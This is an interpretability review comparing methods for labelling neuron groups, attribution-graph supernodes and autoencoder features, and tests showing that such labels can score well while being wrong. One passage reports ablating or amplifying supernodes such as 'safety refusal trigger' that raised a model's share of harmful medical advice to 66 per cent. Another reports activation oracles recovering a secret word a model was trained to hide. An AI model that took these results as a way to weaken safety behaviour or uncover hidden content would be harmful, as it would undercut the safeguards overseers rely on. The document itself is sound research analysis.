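Common phrases are the largest class partly because each phrase can have its own group. One group promotes "each" only when "other" should follow, as in "farmers often come together to help each other". Few groups handle grammar, but they apply to many texts. One selects "is" or "are" after "there", and another detects the plural ending "-s".

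"Other" includes groups that respond to a shared word but affect the predictions in varied ways, and groups for which the labeller could find nothing in common in either the prompts or the effects. It makes up 5.3 per cent of the groups, or about 280. The true number without a clear description could be higher, because the instructions discouraged both answers. They allowed the "nothing in common" answer only when nothing else fitted. For varied effects, they gave an expected rate of about 1.5 per cent, taken from a review of 1,378 groups by hand, and warned against using the category much more often than that. The labeller saw only one group per request, so it could not check its own rate, and the warning may have pushed doubtful cases into other classes.

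### A word missing from the examples

One group in the token-suppression class consists of two neurons in layer 29. After "we could conceivably give", the intact model predicts "fractions" with a probability of 0.21, and removing the two neurons raises this to 0.74. Across its prompts, the group consistently makes "fraction" less likely. The prompts are linked by this word, which would dominate the predictions if the group were missing. Someone looking for a shared topic or phrase could miss the link, because the word need not appear in any of the prompts or be the right continuation of any.

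In the labeller's instructions, the sign of such a group is that the same token has a probability of 0.6 to 1.0 after ablation on prompts that otherwise have little in common. This evidence appears only in the predictions after ablation, so reading more prompts would not help.

Descriptions of single neurons can miss a word for the same reason. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model that adds "John" to the prediction when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, though from the texts alone it would seem to respond to two unrelated subjects.

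Labelling a neuron group from ablation evidence sometimes requires reading the texts too. Removing one 42-neuron group changes the top prediction after "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43, which shows only that the group affects a number. The label "multiplication" becomes convincing because the group also affects predictions after "2*8=" and when the model converts kilometres into miles. A labeller needs the texts to see what the affected calculations have in common.

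The suppression labels are also open to doubt. Setting a neuron to zero removes any constant contribution it makes across all texts, whereas the mean ablation that Yao and colleagues used keeps that contribution. If the two "fraction" neurons are active at a similar level most of the time, the rest of the model may have adapted to them during training. "Suppresses 'fraction'" would then describe a constant correction, and the group's prompts would just be those where losing it harms predictions most. Repeating the test with mean ablation could distinguish this from suppression that depends on the text.

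### Whether the labels are right

Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and they treat the class shares only as an illustration of what the groups might do. The labeller is given only prompts on which a group passed the tests. Without prompts that fit the label but don't depend on the group, it can't detect that a label is too broad. The paper reports an independent sample of such prompts only for the "an" group. Many other behaviours lack clear boundaries, so collecting similar samples for them would take a lot of manual work.

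Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had also found earlier evidence that a confident label can be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, they reported high error rates even in the explanations that a language model had rated most confidently.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons in a related project at Goodfire, the company where most of the neuron-group research took place. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and describe what each neuron does. To test a description, they gave it to a second model and asked whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was with random text.

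That figure is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is active only on the word "Colorado" and its description is "US states". Most random passages mention no state, so the judge would usually be right even though the label is far too broad. Passages about Texas or Ohio would be a harder test.

Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity at each token. Replacing the real activity with the simulation undid 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could undo. This is better evidence, because the description has to capture the activity that the model's predictions depend on. The result covers only the stronger activations, but these account for most of a neuron's influence. In a further test, the descriptions made it possible to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than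 anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

A similar test would suit the neuron groups. The labeller's description of a typical prompt is supposed to be detailed enough for someone to write more like it, so researchers could write new prompts from it and check whether the group explains them. Shilov and colleagues report no such test. Describing each neuron separately would not replace it, because a neuron's importance can depend on which others are present, as in the "an" group.

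### Nine prompts in ten

Because the groups come from a broad sample of text, we can also measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain. Together they explain 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts, so about nine prompts in ten have no group to label. This figure counts a prompt as explained if a single group passes the tests in even one layer. If a group has to pass in at least four layers at once, coverage falls to 8.7 per cent, and with twelve layers it falls to 3.3 per cent. Groups of at most 16 neurons are enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7 per cent of prompts, which is most of the total coverage.

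The class shares describe an even smaller part of the model's behaviour, because they include only groups found at a resolution of 256, which explain 5.7 per cent of prompts. "Common phrases", the largest class, therefore accounts for less than 2 per cent of all held-out prompts.

In a separate run on one million prompts, the real groups reached a coverage of 9.94 per cent and random groups reached 2.91 per cent. The researchers made the random groups by shuffling neurons between the real groups within each layer, so every group kept its size and its layers. Some shuffled groups probably pass because they contain one very influential neuron, like the critical member of the copying group, and the other neurons matter little. If so, some real groups may also contain members that have little to do with their effect, and a label for the whole group would really describe only one or two neurons.

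The remaining 90 per cent could still contain behaviours that depend on a few neurons. The method could miss these if the sample includes too few relevant prompts, the attribution scores overlook the right neurons, or the algorithm separates neurons that work together. It also examines only the last token, so in a prompt like "2+5=" it can't find neurons that respond to the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions. Further resolutions would add very little, since fourteen of them gave coverage of 10.4 per cent.

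It is unclear how coverage would change in a larger model. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of Qwen they tested raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover all the neurons a prediction needs across the whole model, so they don't conflict with finding a group of six that is sufficient within six layers. They suggest that larger models could have many more groups to label, even if each group stays small.

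## Automatic descriptions of circuits by language models

Finding a circuit produces a list of model parts and the estimated strengths of the connections between them. The list might show that a neuron in layer 17 raised the logit of "Austin" and that a neuron in layer 9 helped to activate it, but not that the layer 9 neuron is related to Texas. An analyst has to work out what each part represents, as Marks and colleagues did for clusters 382 and 475, and usually groups the parts into supernodes.

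Researchers call a circuit traced for a single prompt an **attribution graph**. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate that a researcher takes one to two hours to annotate one in full. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take six months to a year of full-time work.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the parts of a circuit by attribution and then has a language model describe each group. Patel and colleagues instead have a model describe each part first and then group the descriptions, so anything the descriptions miss can't affect the grouping.

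### Attribution profiles

ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs) works on neurons, and finds its circuits with the method from Arora and colleagues' earlier paper on neuron circuits. For each neuron and prompt it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

input(i) = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

output(j) = a × ∂logit(j)/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the vector for the i-th prompt token, and logit(j) is the logit of the j-th candidate next token. The input list estimates how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the output list estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate. On the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a neuron for Texas should get most of its input from "Dallas" and have positive outputs for "Austin" and "Texas".

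Analysts often look at the words just before where a neuron is most active. ADAG's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest that this misses a lot. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. On the output side, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

To group neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

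similarity = 2 × s(in) × s(out) / (s(in) + s(out))

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 have a combined similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their outputs are opposed, the combined similarity is zero, however similar their inputs are. This matters for labelling because no short phrase can describe a group in which some neurons raise "Austin" and others lower it. ADAG averages the combined similarities over the prompts where both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering. The researchers choose the number of clusters.

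On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposed outputs, compared with 10.3 per cent of pairs for k-means on the two lists joined together. But the clusters were not well separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a member's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Many neurons could presumably have gone into a neighbouring cluster, which might then have needed a different label.

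### Scoring a description by simulation

ADAG averages the profiles of a supernode's neurons and gives the result to an explainer, a language model that writes one description of the inputs and another of the outputs. A second model, the simulator, predicts the true values from a description and the prompts. The description's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

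In an invented example, a supernode's true input values for "state", "containing" and "Dallas" are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. Given the description "Dallas", the simulator might predict 0, 0 and 1, for a score of 0.99. Given the description "the word 'state'", it might predict 1, 0 and 0, for a score of −0.41.

The researchers compared the explainer with a human expert on eight supernodes already built by hand for the Dallas question. The expert received the same examples as the explainer, and the same kind of simulator scored both.

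| Supernode | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.846 |
| capital | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| location | 0.618 | 0.771 | 0.579 | 0.739 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
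| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Judging by the mean scores, the model seems to match the expert on inputs and clearly beat the expert on outputs. But each of the model's scores is the best of 20 attempts, chosen using the same simulator that produces the score. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the input scores substantially, so a single attempt would probably have done worse than the expert on inputs. For inputs, the explainer and simulator were also fine-tuned as a pair for this job, so the simulator may work better with descriptions in the explainer's style than with an expert's.

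The lead on outputs is large, but some of it may come from copying. The explainer receives the true output values, rescaled from −10 to 10, and some of the descriptions it wrote for other supernodes repeat them. One description scores "June" (the start of "Juneau") at +10 and "Alaska" at +4. A simulator given this description can return the numbers without relying on any general account of what the supernode does. Scoring the descriptions on prompts the explainer had not received would prevent this.

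A high score doesn't guarantee that a description makes sense, either. The best-scoring input description for one cluster starts with the non-word "mustacheardownloader".

### Ablating the supernodes

For the full set of capital questions, a third model reduced each pair of descriptions to a label of one to three words. Labels of the form "not[…]" mark supernodes that suppress something. The researchers then set each supernode's neurons to zero to see how the answer to the Dallas question changed. The table shows some of the results.

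| Supernode ablated | Most likely answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |
| Hawaii Hilo | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.6% |

The first two ablations fit their labels well. Without the supernode that promotes the start of a capital's name, the model outputs the state, and without "Dallas Texas" it becomes much less certain which state to use. Austin is still its top answer, so other neurons must also carry information about Texas. These results agree with the earlier work on hand-made supernodes. But 22 of the 25 ablations left Austin at 94 per cent or more, so the Dallas question barely tests most of the labels.

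The short labels predict the effects of ablation less well on other questions. On one whose answer is Atlanta, the model gives "Georgia" a higher probability. Ablating several unrelated supernodes left Atlanta at about 34 per cent, which is probably close to its normal probability. Ablating "not[southern capitals]" should have raised it, but Atlanta fell to 26.6 per cent while Georgia rose. The explainer's longer description accounts for this because it lists the names of southern states as well as their capitals among the suppressed tokens, while the short label omits the states.

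The short labels also vary. Cluster 36 is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one of ADAG's tables and "state tokens" in another, and cluster 51 appears as both "not[Warwick geography]" and "not[factual answers]". The labelling model had instructions to be as specific and distinctive as possible, which may encourage it to pick out one vivid example. In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, ablating a supernode labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced Austin from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent on the Dallas question. The paper's text more sensibly describes it as a broad supernode for capitals.

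Results on addition were also mixed. For 18 + 24, ablating most supernodes left the probability of 42 at about 92 or 93 per cent. Removing "correct even operand sums" lowered it to 81.2 per cent and made 41 and 43 more likely, as its label suggests. But removing "first operand 86" lowered it by about as much, although the problem contains no 86, and removing "sums near 42" had almost no effect. No single ablation changed the top answer, so several supernodes may be able to do the same job, as in Shilov and colleagues' group for the words after "an".

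### Labels that predict the wrong effect

The clearest disagreements between labels and effects come from ADAG's study of harmful medical advice. The researchers sampled 50 answers from Llama after each change to a supernode, and a language model judged how many were harmful. With no change, 28 per cent were. Going by the labels, suppressing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but their share fell to 0 per cent. The share rose to 56 per cent when the researchers suppressed "unsafe pill advice framing", which should have reduced it. Doubling the activity of "safety refusal trigger" raised it to 66 per cent, although about a quarter of the answers were then incoherent.

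Correlations would have supported the labels of the two suppressed supernodes, and only the intervention showed a problem. Across many variants of the same request, harmful answers were less common when "medication safety deflection" had a higher attribution score (r = −0.57) and somewhat more common when "unsafe pill advice framing" did (r = 0.24).

One likely reason is that the label and the intervention concern different parts of the answer. ADAG traced the circuits from the last token before the answer, so the output descriptions cover only how an answer might begin. The intervention changed the neurons at every position, and the judge assessed the whole answer. A supernode that promotes a cautious opening could also help the model go on to give advice. The label "safety" would then describe the supernode's effect on the first word but not on the rest of the answer.

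Simulator scores can't detect this kind of error. They measure how well a description predicts an attribution profile, which is an estimate of the supernode's effect on the next token. If the profile poorly predicts what happens over a long answer, a description can score well and still give the wrong sign.

Another supernode in the same study is labeled "urgent medication reminders" in the results table and "medical pronouns" in the text. Suppressing it also reduced harmful answers to zero. The researchers think it is responsible for following instructions in general, which a reader would not guess from either label.

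### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use a simpler procedure, on transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five texts on which it is active and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It receives the 50 most influential features, and proposes and names supernodes for them.
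2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50, and assigns each to an existing supernode, to a new one, or to none.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent supernodes, moving misplaced features and dropping supernodes that seem irrelevant.

In each phase it also receives the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. Annotating a graph costs 3 to 6 cents for about 80 features and 61 cents for about 585.

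Two tests compare the resulting supernodes with those researchers made by hand for 15 graphs. In feature detection, a language model receives a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the feature that belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it receives ten texts and must pick the five that activate the supernode's features.

| Supernodes | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection (%) | Text detection (%) |
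| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| Model, given the top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Model, given the top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Model, given all features | 207.5 | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random groups | – | 22.1 | 54.7 |
| Guessing | – | 10 | 50 |

These tests compare ways of grouping, because a language model wrote the descriptions of the human supernodes too. ADAG instead compared ways of labelling, using human and model descriptions of the same groups.

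The model does better in feature detection partly because it formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group match. People may have grouped features for reasons that don't appear in the descriptions, such as the features' positions in the prompt or their connections to one another. Text detection uses the texts themselves, and the human and automatic groups score about the same on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups did slightly better, at 72.0 against 70.9 per cent.

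Patel and colleagues also tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in one the graph had no relevant features.

The annotating model might have inferred what to look for from the prompt, since its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with a system that explains the roles of model parts. The system seemed competitive with experts on six published tasks, but language models can reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing, and the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete.

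An intervention gives better support for the 97 supernodes. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it, including on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. A stricter test would compare them with equally influential features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) makes such a comparison. It names features by rule, so a feature most active on "Texas" is named "Texas", then suppresses one entity's features and amplifies another's. As a baseline, it changes features chosen only to match the named features' total influence on the graph.

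### Features left without a group

The annotating model is instructed to leave out features that are noisy or unrelated to the prompt. In the first phase, it must not create groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances", and in the third, it must dissolve any that remain. The general guidance allows rare exceptions when a prompt is about grammar, but also lists "say 'is'" among the groups that are never valid.

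This is a serious restriction for some of the 15 test graphs. One comes from "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", and two others also involve verb agreement. An annotating model that followed the rule would have to leave out the features that directly promote the answer. It also couldn't label most of the circuit for cluster 475, which predicts "to" before a verb. Leaving out grammar could matter for ordinary text too, since Shilov and colleagues' few grammatical groups applied to many prompts.

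About 207 of the roughly 585 features in a graph end up in a supernode. Patel and colleagues don't report how many of the others are grammatical, irrelevant or hard to describe. On the capital questions, which had smaller graphs, the method grouped 60.2 per cent of transcoder features but only 21.6 per cent of ordinary neurons. With neurons, it sometimes missed the intermediate step, such as Vermont in a question about Burlington.

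Leaving out features that the model rejects as noise or grammar also makes the detection tests easier, because the wrong options come from the ungrouped features in the same graph. If a "Texas" supernode contains five features and twenty other Texas features are ungrouped, any of those twenty could appear as a wrong option, and picking it would count as an error even though it fits the label. Once the model has gone through the whole graph, most of the twenty will be in the supernode, and the wrong options will tend to be the features it rejected. This probably explains much of the rise in feature detection from about 83 to 93 per cent. It would also put the human groups at a disadvantage, because people grouped only about 34 features per graph. Drawing the wrong options from other supernodes would make the test harder and fairer.

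Patel and colleagues themselves give the best evidence that these scores can be high even when the labels explain little. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by computing single digits exactly and, in parallel, estimating the size of the total. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems, and a language model sorted the names of the 1,885 supernodes into categories. About 65 per cent of the names referred to something on the surface of the problem, such as a particular digit, and 29 per cent referred to producing a number. Only 12 names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the labels scored 87 per cent on feature detection and 70 per cent on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is "internally coherent", not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

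Labels such as "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'" suggest that the problem lies in the texts used to describe the features. These come from a general collection, where numbers are often dates and a plus sign often means "or more". ADAG computed its profiles on 10,000 addition problems and produced labels about sums, though some of them failed under ablation. The evidence a model is given seems to matter at least as much here as its skill in writing descriptions.

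The low cost makes it possible to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from unfinished Wikipedia passages, had a language model rate them, examined the ten most promising, and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma predicts "Fork" after a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North", and supernodes for rivers are active although the text hasn't mentioned water. They suggest that Gemma is planning ahead to name a river, since it continues with "Fork of the Flathead River". But the river features might simply be part of what makes "Fork" likely. The search excluded passages where the next word was a common function word, so it could not have found a circuit for "are" or "to".

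### Models trained to put activations into words

A more direct approach is to train a language model to read activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert one model's activations into the input of another, which learns to answer questions about them. When a model had learned never to reveal a secret word, the oracle named the word correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. But an oracle's answer doesn't show how the model works, and Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong without indicating low confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, got more accurate answers and better estimates of confidence by having the oracle score a list of possible answers. This requires someone to write the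 list in advance, which is difficult for a cluster nobody has yet described.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the answers easier to check by first reducing the activations to a short list of active concepts. A second model answers questions from that list alone, so an analyst can see which concepts it had. The concepts still need labels, which come from the texts that activate them most. In one example, the system must tell whether a model assumes a user is male. The relevant concepts have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the conversation. The concepts evidently carry information about men in general, but the labels describe only their most typical examples.

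Recent evaluations of explanations of behaviour are not very encouraging. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised their oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but its answers still often contain invented details. They also warn that an oracle can succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools based on activations help to predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None did better than a prediction from the transcript alone. One of the tools was a natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe an activation so that a second model can reconstruct it from the description. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the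 causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

Longer training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the descriptions got better and then worse at naming a plausible technique behind a model's answer to a mathematics problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. They explain that details that help to rebuild the activation may displace details that would help a reader. A description that repeated the original text word for word would also allow a good reconstruction, much as an ADAG description can help its simulator by repeating the scores.

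## Tests of labels written from examples

A label written after reading examples can fit all of them and still be wrong. Four experiments tested how reliable such labels are. Only one used clusters, so the other three results need some adjustment before they apply to clusters.

### One neuron, three subjects

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each neuron they studied, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

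Neuron 221 seemed to represent something different in each kind of text. Its top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who read only one collection could have confidently written a label that didn't fit the next.

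Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Some of the top examples came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern (%) | Only one did (%) | Neither did (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top examples for a neuron (25 sets) | 80 | 8 | 12 |
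| Top examples for a random direction (33 sets) | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14 | 38 | 48 |

The top sentences for a random direction were as easy to describe as those for a neuron, even though nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the neighbours change with the collection. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

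In 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common within a single collection as the neuron's activation rose. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

A clustering algorithm groups examples with similar numbers, so its clusters should be readable whenever those numbers reflect a text's subject. This is a reason not to treat readability as evidence about the mechanism, especially for clusters based on activations. One advantage of clusters over neurons is that an analyst can read all the members instead of only the ten most extreme examples. But the members all come from one pool of text, so a label that works for Wikipedia might fail for novels.

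### Error rates of confident explanations

An earlier project used GPT-4 to explain 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the explanations by simulation, much as ADAG did later. In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited 300 explanations sampled from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent.

To measure precision, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked how many fitted the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

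The original scores rarely revealed this because each used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "2000 and 2001". The test can detect the error only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although its precision is only 50 per cent if the two years are equally common.

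Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This may not mean the score is poor, because all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a fairly good score would probably have a low correlation over so narrow a range. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero. The explanations mostly described strong activations, so some of the errors may concern weak ones that hardly affect the model.

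In a second test, the researchers checked whether the neurons affect the model's answers in the way their explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers tried such replacements for numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by their explanations worked about as well as random ones, except for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words worked much better, so the model had suitable neurons that the explanations did not identify.

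For clusters, the precision result matters most, because reading a cluster's members misses the same errors as the ten-text score. The recall result may be too pessimistic for clusters, because many neurons are active on unrelated kinds of text, whereas clustering algorithms are designed to group similar examples.

### People labelling clusters of errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested labels that people wrote for automatically found clusters of photographs on which an object detection model often fails. Slice discovery algorithms find these clusters, called slices, in the hope that a person can then say what makes the photographs difficult.

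The researchers produced 20 slices with each of two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they made 20 more by drawing photographs at random from the model's errors. Fifteen students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 slices and, for each one, described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

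To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers searched for other photographs that matched it, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to check 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses (%) | Photographs matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
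| --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |

Overall, 51 per cent were correct. Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. Part of that advantage may come from the test, because Domino groups photographs using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and the researchers also used CLIP to find the photographs for checking. PlaneSpot uses the vision model's own activations, so it is closer to the methods used on language models.

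The number of matching photographs in a slice measures something like recall, and it did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, only 60 per cent of hypotheses were correct, about the same as for all the hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose the model finds the giraffe in 160 of 200 photographs that also contain a zebra. That is 80 per cent, close to its usual 83 per cent for giraffes. But an algorithm that looks for errors could fill a slice with 18 of the 40 failures, and anyone who read the slice would conclude that zebras make the model miss giraffes.

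People also disagreed about what the slices represented. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices, and all three hypotheses differed for 30 per cent. A single analyst's label for a cluster may therefore depend partly on who wrote it.

These hypotheses were claims about accuracy, unlike labels for clusters in a language model, but the same selection problem affects both. Michaud and colleagues kept only predictions that a small model made with near certainty, so a label such as "continues a number sequence" does not indicate how often the model fails to continue one.

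### Readable features in a model that has learned nothing

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so labels for its features shouldn't pass a test meant to detect learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised parameters. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. In a test called fuzzing, it then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the feature.

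Trained and randomised versions scored similarly in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance only for a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

The control suggests that the randomised models did so well because they still gave each word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder could find features for single words without any learning in the network. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and in the randomised models it was usually concentrated on one or a few. The descriptions could hide this. One such feature was described as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but in all three of its top examples it was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark. Unlike the randomised models, the trained models had some features that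 were spread over many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is poor evidence of learned computation, though they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models. The same problem could affect clusters, since in most of the gradient clusters that Michaud and colleagues read, every example had the same predicted token. A useful control would cluster the same texts using a randomised copy of the model. If those clusters were just as readable, their readability would come from the texts.

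Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. When they forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point, descriptions of the features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. However, the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. In a stricter version, they fixed at random which inputs each feature responded to, and only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. The evidence that meaningless features can score well is therefore weaker than it appears from the first comparison.

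### Harder tests

Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Many projects use a similar design, which has the weakness Huang and colleagues identified in the ten-text scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in such scores comes from how researchers set up the tests.

Details of the test can even make the label unnecessary. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features. In a set of tests on GPT-2, incorrectly marked texts had 3.6 marks on average and correctly marked ones 1.9. A rule that ignored the explanation and only compared the number of marks with the number used for incorrect texts was right 96.9 per cent of the time. Language models that did have the explanation were right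 83.8 per cent of the time. (Both figures average the accuracy on the two kinds of text.)

This doesn't mean the language models were counting marks. The model Chen tested was about as accurate without the cue, and Heap and colleagues' control scored near chance, so their scorer probably wasn't relying on such a cue either. Still, a good score is evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation scores badly on the same test. On texts that Chen cut at random points, the scorer's predictions of a feature's activity correlated at 0.331 with the true values when it had the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it had another feature's.

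Even an accurate label may fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels that Marks and colleagues had written by hand for 722 features and found only 235 different ones. "Plural nouns" described 101 features, so a statement that the model uses "the plural-noun feature" would be ambiguous. The labellers' notes qualify some of these labels, for example with "scientific contexts", but the qualifications are lost when someone copies only the label. Sharing a label isn't always a mistake, since features in different layers may carry the same information.

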